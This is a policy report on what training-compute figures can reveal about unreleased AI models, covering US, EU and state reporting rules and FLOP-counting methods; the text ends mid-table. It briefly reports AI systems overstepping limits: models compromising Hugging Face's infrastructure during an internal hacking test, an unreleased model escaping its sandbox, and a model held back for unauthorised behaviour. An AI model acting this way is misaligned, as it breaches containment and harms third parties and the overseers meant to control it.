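# What training-compute reports reveal about unreleased AI models

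## What a regulator can see, and what it wants to know

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify models that deserve official attention. A US executive order of October 2023, for example, asked developers to report on models above $10^{26}$ operations. Regulators use this measure because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because a developer can count operations long before anyone knows what the finished model will do.

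The developer can test an unreleased model at will, but a government that receives a training-compute report has only an operation count, perhaps with a figure for the volume of training data and some records from the run. Officials want to know whether the model could break into a defended computer network, whether it could take over much of the work of AI research, and how long it could keep going without a person checking on it. The report doesn't include this information directly, so officials have to infer it from how the developer trained the model.

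### Models that nobody outside can test

A model can be unavailable to outsiders because it has not finished training, the company keeps it for its own staff, or the company cancelled a planned release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a model in each situation between August and November 2026.

The model in training was Astra. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for its latest deployment models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It also kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. Part of the reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was preliminary evidence that the upcoming Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules label Critical. Until customers got GPT-6 Astra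 in September, the public had to rely on OpenAI's statements about what the model could do.

Outsiders often have even less information about internal models. In November OpenAI published a chart of how well its successive models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, redraws the chart and marks OpenAI's internal model with a hollow square. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, the strongest one the company was selling. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

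OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR described a delay, but Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) described a cancellation, and said the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, because the decision changed who could use the model without changing its abilities. Anyone who judged the state of the art that month by the models on sale would have underestimated it.

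### Why waiting for the product is late

Much product regulation starts when customers get the product. People complain, journalists and researchers investigate, and an authority orders a fix. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) grants that something like this works for released AI, since companies often make real improvements once problems become visible. It argues that internal deployment removes this mechanism entirely. Its main point is that internal use is "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its own models now determines which products appear later and how soon. This argument becomes stronger as those models do more of the research.

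Harm can also happen with no product in sight. In July 2026 OpenAI models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reporting on the slowdown that followed, wrote of an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A rule that starts at market entry would have had nothing to attach to. (It would do better against harms that need many users, such as mass-produced fraud. The case for acting earlier is weaker there.)

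Governments can see little at present. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Outside evaluators sometimes see much more, but they cannot always share what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the evaluators' reasoning.

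Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Such disclosure depends on the company's willingness. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, regulators face a circular problem because they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what they can do, and they need oversight powers to get the information that oversight requires.

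A mandatory compute report is one way into that circle, since it gives regulators some information before release. Critics such as Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the capabilities of internal models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them. But a count of training operations is only indirect evidence of capabilities, and it doesn't cover the other three.

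### The terms of a training report

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, which people often confuse with the speed of a chip, measured in FLOP per second. A chip that sustains $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a day performs about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so about 11,600 such chips would need 100 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. Training compute is the total under a stated rule for what to count. The rule matters because developers run a lot of computation around a model that may or may not belong to its training.

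Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning on tasks. The research group Epoch AI explains in a 2025 essay, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, that post-training can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from complying with malicious requests.

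Pre-training loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. Take a held-out text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Its perplexity, $e^L$, is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called "log-perplexity". Better prediction also allows better compression, because a text takes less space to store when a model can predict most of it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pre-training as training a compressor on a very large corpus.

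A loss figure depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies are not directly comparable, as Mowshowitz points out. It also covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

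Capability is what a model can do with a given set of tools, amount of time and number of attempts. Evaluators estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. A regulator usually cares about a narrower skill, such as breaking into networks, and two models with the same index score can differ in that skill.

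A run log is the record a developer keeps during training. It includes the loss over time, test results for checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through), the settings, hardware use and interruptions. Unlike the FLOP total, which measures only the overall amount of computation, the log shows how training progressed.

### Trigger or evidence

A compute figure can serve two purposes, and arguments about it often go wrong because people slide from one to the other.

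A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has to notify an authority, run tests or report incidents. Exceeding the threshold doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this use of compute because compute correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler propose it as an "initial filter" that leads to notification and then to evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can inform the choice of safeguards. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. That is tolerable in a filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing, and an authority that fears missing dangerous models can lower the threshold.

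Using a compute total as evidence of a model's ability is much more demanding than using it as a threshold, because the total must then support a claim about the model itself. Lowering the threshold does not make that claim more accurate. If two developers report the same total, the threshold rightly treats them alike. But an official who takes the total as a measure of ability must also conclude that the two models are about equally able. Their abilities may differ widely, because one developer had better methods or used a larger share of its compute for reinforcement learning.

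The trigger does rely partly on the evidence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models, using compute as a proxy for capability. It justifies this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute. Pre-selection requires only the weaker claim that the models worth worrying about mostly lie above the threshold. Epoch AI also distinguishes identifying which models deserve scrutiny from precisely predicting what they can do. It warns that even the weaker claim could fail if the compute that rules count becomes a shrinking part of what makes models capable.

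Compute thresholds can be useful even if two models trained with the same amount of compute have very different abilities, and a model below the threshold may still be harmful. A report required by law may be the only official document about an unreleased model, so somebody will read it as evidence of what the model can do, whatever the law intended.

### From the reported figure to an estimate of ability

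Read as evidence, a report supports an estimate only through a chain of steps, which a rough formula makes easier to follow:

$$\text{ability} \approx g\big(f(e \cdot C)\big) + \Delta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{use}}$$

Here $C$ is pre-training compute, which the regulator has to work out from the reported figure. The factor $e$ is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the scaling law's reference date, and $e \cdot C$ is effective compute. The scaling law $f$ maps effective compute to loss, and $g$ maps loss to ability. The last two terms are the contributions of post-training and the conditions of use. Adding them is a simplification because, as Epoch AI notes, reasoning training works better on a strong pre-trained model.

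The reported figure can differ from $C$ because of bookkeeping errors. Two developers who do identical work can report different totals if only one counts the computation used to generate artificial training text. Epoch AI names other items that a count can miss, such as the large "teacher" model that a smaller model learns to imitate. Clear rules and an audit could remove most of this error, but we can't expect to remove most of the error in later steps.

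A regulator's estimate of loss from compute is uncertain because the regulator does not know the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data mix, optimiser and other choices that determine how well a developer uses its compute. Researchers fit a scaling law to runs that share a recipe, so the law may not hold for the reported run, which may also be larger than any used in the fit. Knowing the data volume reduces the uncertainty somewhat, because data is one of the law's inputs.

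The regulator then has to infer a model's abilities from its loss, which is difficult. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may hardly change it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. People can match capabilities to loss for models they have tested, but for an unreleased model the regulator needs to predict them.

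Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given loss, so an old scaling law makes a new model look weaker than it is, and the error grows every year. Its size is hard to estimate because companies have commercial reasons to keep their improvements secret.

Post-training makes total compute a less accurate guide to a model's ability, because the same total can cover very different mixtures of pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training, a kind of post-training, likely raises ability much more per operation than further pre-training does. Even an exact pre-training loss figure would not determine a model's ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models anyone can download, newer ones score higher on the Epoch index than older ones with the same pre-training loss.

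Conditions of use are the one source of error that can grow after the developer files the report. Users give a model tools, web access or a coding environment, and let it use more inference compute (the computation needed to run a trained model), for example on long reasoning. An estimate of the model's abilities that was right at filing can therefore become too low within months. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, whose software makes Anthropic's model a much better programmer without further training.

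Together, these errors tend to make the estimate too low. Mistakes about the recipe, or about how loss translates into a skill, can go either way and may partly cancel. But leaving items out of the count, using old formulas, and ignoring post-training and later use mostly lead to underestimates. An uncorrected estimate is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, though a model can still be weaker than estimated if its training run went badly.

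## What developers have had to report

An estimate of this kind needs a reported compute figure, which laws rarely require developers to provide. US rules have used compute mainly to decide which developers must report, and the reports cover other matters, such as security, test results and written safety policies. But in the European Union, officials can demand the number of operations used in training.

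### The 2023 order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin collecting information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, learns mostly without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is useful across many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

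A model still met this definition if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. In the think tank CNAS's annotated copy of the order (2023), Paul Scharre explained that training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can remove its safeguards.

Nobody can check the part about danger until the model exists and someone has tested it. Section 4.2 got around this by telling Commerce to write technical conditions, and by setting interim ones that a company could check in advance. The reporting duty applied to:

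- any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than $10^{23}$ operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI.

The cluster line corresponds to about 100,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach $10^{26}$ operations in 11.6 days. Real runs are well below the maximum, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. Commerce could therefore see from a cluster report who could soon cross the model line. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological line in under 17 minutes, which puts that line within reach of far more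 organisations.

A company with a model above a reporting threshold had to describe its ongoing and planned training, including the physical and digital protections around it. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how it secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful abilities and flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

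Section 4.2 required owners of large clusters to report the total computing power of each one, but it did not expressly require model developers to report the number of operations used in training, the volume of training data or a loss curve. An official who received a developer's report could conclude that the training total was above $10^{26}$ operations, or soon would be, but it might have been much higher. Commerce could probably have asked for the exact figure, because the order's category of training activities was broad. But the order was designed to use compute to decide who had to report, and tests to find out what the model could do.

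Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Section 705 of the act allows the president to demand information from industry. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) reports that governments had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of defence industries. Prominent Republican officials called the new use unlawful, and the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that an emergency statute should not be used this way in peacetime. Bullock thought the critics could reasonably call this bad policy but had a weak legal case, because the act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

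### Why $10^{26}$

The order gives no reason for the figure. Its drafters most likely wanted a round number just above the largest models of the day. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, took about $5 \times 10^{25}$. The White House had already used similar reasoning in July 2023, when it obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

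On these estimates, no publicly known model exceeded $10^{26}$ in 2023, and GPT-4 reached a fifth of it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an Epoch AI survey. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought that a few models had passed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. So the order targeted planned models from the start, and the first public models known to exceed its main threshold came after its repeal.

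By contrast, one model had already crossed the reporting threshold for biological models. Epoch AI estimated that training xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. But the Commerce Department could hardly have expected its developers to file a report.

### Commerce's survey and its quarterly rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It treats the answers as confidential, so the public never learned what the companies reported or how useful officials found it.

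The survey collected information only once, and Commerce wanted it regularly. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register. The proposal would have required companies to email the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above $10^{26}$ operations or planned one within six months. The same requirement would have applied to companies acquiring or building a large cluster. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct incomplete filings, and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

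The bureau also raised the networking speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its chips over several sites. Biological models would have had a separate survey. The proposal defined training to include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a first step towards the rules needed to decide what counts in a reported total.

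How early Commerce learned of a run would have depended on how far ahead the company planned it. In the proposal's example, a notification due on April 15 had to list everything planned until October 15. A company that intended to start a run in September would therefore have answered the first questions by about the end of May. But if a company decided in late April to start a run in May, its next notification would not have been due until July 15, and a run lasting the five weeks given above could have finished by then.

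Early notice was also limited because the bureau was required to ask for red-team results only for models that the company had already developed. For a planned run, there would be nothing to test except perhaps earlier models, so officials would have had to judge its likely result from its size and whatever else the company told them. Later quarterly answers could have supplied test results. The questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so the bureau could also have asked for the operation total, the amount of data or the run log. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the rule as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research, which is a wider purpose than keeping a list of big runs.

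The reporting burden looks modest. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The leading developers did not object to mandatory reporting as such in their comments on the proposal. Bullock reports that Anthropic wanted to file twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer. OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

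President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the instruction that had led to the proposed rule. Comments on the rule had closed the previous October. The November 2024 copy in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, was still labeled as unfinished. Commerce does not appear to have published a final rule or a formal withdrawal since, and the proposal lapsed. Nobody tested in court whether section 705 allows indefinite reporting of this kind.

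### Federal review after the repeal

A different federal scheme now covers some of the same ground. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets it out, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials develop classified benchmarks for hacking and cyber defence, and a model's results determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

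The new order reverses the 2023 design, in which training compute was the trigger and test results were part of the report. The trigger is now the test result, so an official who has it no longer needs to guess at a model's hacking ability from its training compute. But a test requires a working model and a developer willing to share it, and participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. It also expects that participating companies may face probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results. The order does not require developers to report training runs.

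Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The duties that bind developers today therefore come from the EU and US states.

### The EU's AI Act

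The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4 would have exceeded it in 2023. Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results, training data size and number of users.

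Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. The second part matters for unreleased models because developers have to allocate chips and money long before a large run ends. They therefore usually know early that the run will pass $10^{25}$, as the Act's recitals also note. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for the compute presumption means a figure or at least a reasoned estimate.

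Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), training time, the number of data points, the provenance of the data, the training methods and the main design choices. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. Article 55 requires them to carry out these evaluations, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

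Developers must report compute, data volume and some details of the training method, which is close to what an official would want for estimating a model's ability from its training. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

The Act's weak point is that its duties are tied to the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on models before they are placed on the market or put into service, so a notice sent during training concerns a model that the developer means to sell. A recital adds that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If an internal model does much of the research behind the next product, a regulator could argue that it is essential to that product,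 while a developer would answer that the law means processes that directly serve customers. Testing before release looks more clearly exempt, although the compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during such a test.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above \$500 million.

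Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of a model. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the report must include intended uses, restrictions on use, the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company doesn't have to include a compute figure. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that a developer meets the requirement if it publishes this information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model. The firm contrasts the California law with the EU's, under which developers send their disclosures directly to regulators.

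A separate reporting requirement covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets in writing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, only staff who need to know may see these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and state whether the incident involved internal use.

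For a regulator who wants to know what an internal model can do, this summary may be more useful than an operation count because it draws on the developer's own tests, though the developer both designs the assessment and writes the summary. The legislature chose to leave out some stronger tools. The law firm ZwillGen says SB 53 omits several requirements of SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, such as safety procedures before training begins and annual third-party audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from \$10 million to \$1 million and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures.

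The revenue test leaves a gap for unreleased models. If a well-funded laboratory trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, sold nothing and kept the model for its own research, it would not count as a large developer and would not have to provide quarterly summaries. It would not have to provide a transparency report either, because it had released nothing. The state would learn of the model only after a critical safety incident or if an employee came forward.

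California can change its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review the evidence on them every year, starting by January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Carnegie Endowment links this review to the possibility that better algorithms will let developers train riskier models below the compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger aim as producing evidence for later policy by having companies explain their practices and giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

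### New York and Illinois

Following California's example, New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025 and Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These elements do not include a duty to file an operation count, though size still helps determine which developers the laws cover.

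New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and has already opened registration for them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028 under SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first state law to do so. An auditor with access to company records could learn far more about an unreleased model than a state office that only receives filings. How much of that reaches the state depends on what the audit reports must contain.

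The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the three states' rules a national standard in practice. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's national policy framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as bills built on published safety frameworks have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts.

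### The duties compared

The answers for New York and Illinois about timing and internal use are less certain than the others because they are based partly on the similarity of those states' laws to California's.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Does the authority receive a compute figure? | Does the duty start before release? | Does it reach models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | For clusters, yes. For models, only that the run is above the line, unless Commerce asked for more | Yes, from the intent to develop | Yes |
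| Commerce's quarterly rule | Proposed, never in force | As above, with wide power to ask for more | Yes, up to six months before a run | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Not required | Yes, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Only if the developer volunteers the model |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, in the notice and on request | Yes, for models meant for the market | Mostly no |
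| California SB 53 | In force | No | Partly: the framework and internal-use summaries do, the transparency report comes with release | Yes, for developers with revenue above \$500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No such duty among its main requirements | Probably, for the framework | Probably |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | No such duty among its main requirements | Probably, for the framework | Probably |

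The binding rule that gives officials the best data for an estimate is also the weakest on models that never reach the market. California's law is stronger on those models but gives officials less useful data for an estimate. Developers could in principle give one agency both kinds of information, but no agency is currently entitled to both.

Only the EU's documentation includes data volume, given as the number of data points, which need not be tokens. Neither the 2023 order nor the AI Act mentions loss curves or run logs by name. The Commission could still try to get them under Article 91, which lets it request additional information it needs to check a provider's compliance. To request a run's log, an official would have to know that the run existed and explain why the log is relevant to a legal duty.

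## How training compute is counted, and what the count leaves out

Developers usually estimate training compute rather than measure it. They can start from the chips used and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how officials will apply the AI Act, accept either method. A provider may also choose another method, as long as it believes the total is accurate within 30% and documents its assumptions. A provider could therefore honestly estimate $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model whose true total is slightly above the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$.

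### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

$$C = N \times H \times L \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $H$ is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, $L$ is the length of the run in seconds, and $U$ is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 90 days (about $7.8 \times 10^6$ seconds) at 35% utilisation:

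$$C = 10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \times 0.35 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they do arithmetic well below their peak speed. At 25% utilisation the same run would come to $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and at 50%, the value the Commission assumes in its own examples, to $3.9 \times 10^{26}$. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was busy, which is easily mistaken for utilisation. That share can be close to 100% while the chip does only a third of the arithmetic it could, and using it in the formula would then give a total almost three times the true one.

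A chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The developer therefore has to use the chip's peak speed for the precision at which it trained the model. An official who used the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would get about half the true total.

### Counting from the model

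The other method counts the operations that the model needs for each token. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about 4 FLOP more. For a model with $P$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens, the total is

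$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, $P$ has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. A model with 4 trillion parameters that uses an eighth of them for each token has 500 billion active parameters, so using the full 4 trillion would make the compute total eight times too high.

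The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the sequence, because the compute it takes depends on the sequence's length. In a standard transformer, attention adds a fraction of roughly $n/12d$ to the total, where $n$ is the number of tokens per training sequence and $d$ is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). With a width of 12,000, sequences of 8,000 tokens add about 6%, while sequences of 100,000 tokens add about 70%, unless the developer uses a form of attention that takes less compute. The Commission instead treats the formula as safe if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the context length. Every large language model meets that condition, so it doesn't identify the cases where long sequences make the formula inaccurate.

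Compute for reinforcement learning is counted in two parts. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. It then learns from some or all of those attempts, which takes the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. To estimate the total, an official would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many it learned from.

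### What the data volume adds

If a report gives both the compute and the data volume, an official can rearrange the formula to find the size of the model. For $10^{26}$ FLOP and 30 trillion tokens,

$$P \approx \frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 3 \times 10^{13}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{11}$$

or about 560 billion active parameters. If the compute figure could be 30% off in either direction, the answer lies between about 390 and 720 billion.

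Training compute alone does not determine a model's size. One unnamed model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and took $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens.

The calculation works only if $D$ is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. A third model in the annex, with 2.6 billion parameters, was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens. If its developer had reported the size of the dataset instead, the formula would have implied more than 400 billion parameters.

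The compute and data figures also have to cover the same stages of training. The data volume usually refers to pre-training text, while a legal compute total includes post-training. If 30% of the $10^{26}$ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the estimate of active parameters falls from 560 billion to about 390 billion.

### Checking one method against the other

The two methods mostly draw on different records. Chip numbers and dates come from the people who run the data centre, while parameter and token counts come from the researchers who designed the run. A mistake in one set of records will therefore often make the two estimates disagree.

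The 90-day run above came to $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the developer also reports 30 trillion tokens and 1.5 trillion active parameters, the model formula gives the same total. If it reports 560 billion active parameters, the formula gives only $10^{26}$, and the chips would have averaged just 13% utilisation, which is low enough to question. The same chips may have done reinforcement learning or unrelated experiments, part of the run may have failed, or somebody may have made a mistake or misreported a figure.

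A smaller disagreement may only reflect whether each estimate counts recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds 2 FLOP to the usual 6, which is a third more. The Commission lets providers leave these operations out, but a simple hardware count includes them because the chips do perform them. Two careful estimates of the same run can therefore differ by slightly more than the 30% margin.

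Outsiders can check part of the hardware figure. Many developers rent their chips, and *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how cloud companies could work out whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used, mostly from non-confidential information they already have. No outsider has equivalent records of a secret model's parameters, so an official depends on the developer's documents for those.

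### What the rules count

Both methods give a total for whatever computation the developer decides to include, and readers can't always tell what that is. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that cites a later clarification on social media, this figure includes reinforcement learning. But this doesn't settle whether it also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training data that models produce) or to train other models that helped produce the Claude models.

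Executive Order 14110 left the same questions open, because it set a threshold without explaining how to count compute. Epoch AI describes the approach behind the threshold as counting only pre-training and post-training compute. The Commission's rule is broader, and says that providers checking whether a model has systemic risk should generally include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to its capabilities. The Commission lists exceptions, which it may change as the technology changes.

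| Computation | Included under the 2023 order, on Epoch AI's reading? | Included under the Commission's guidelines? |
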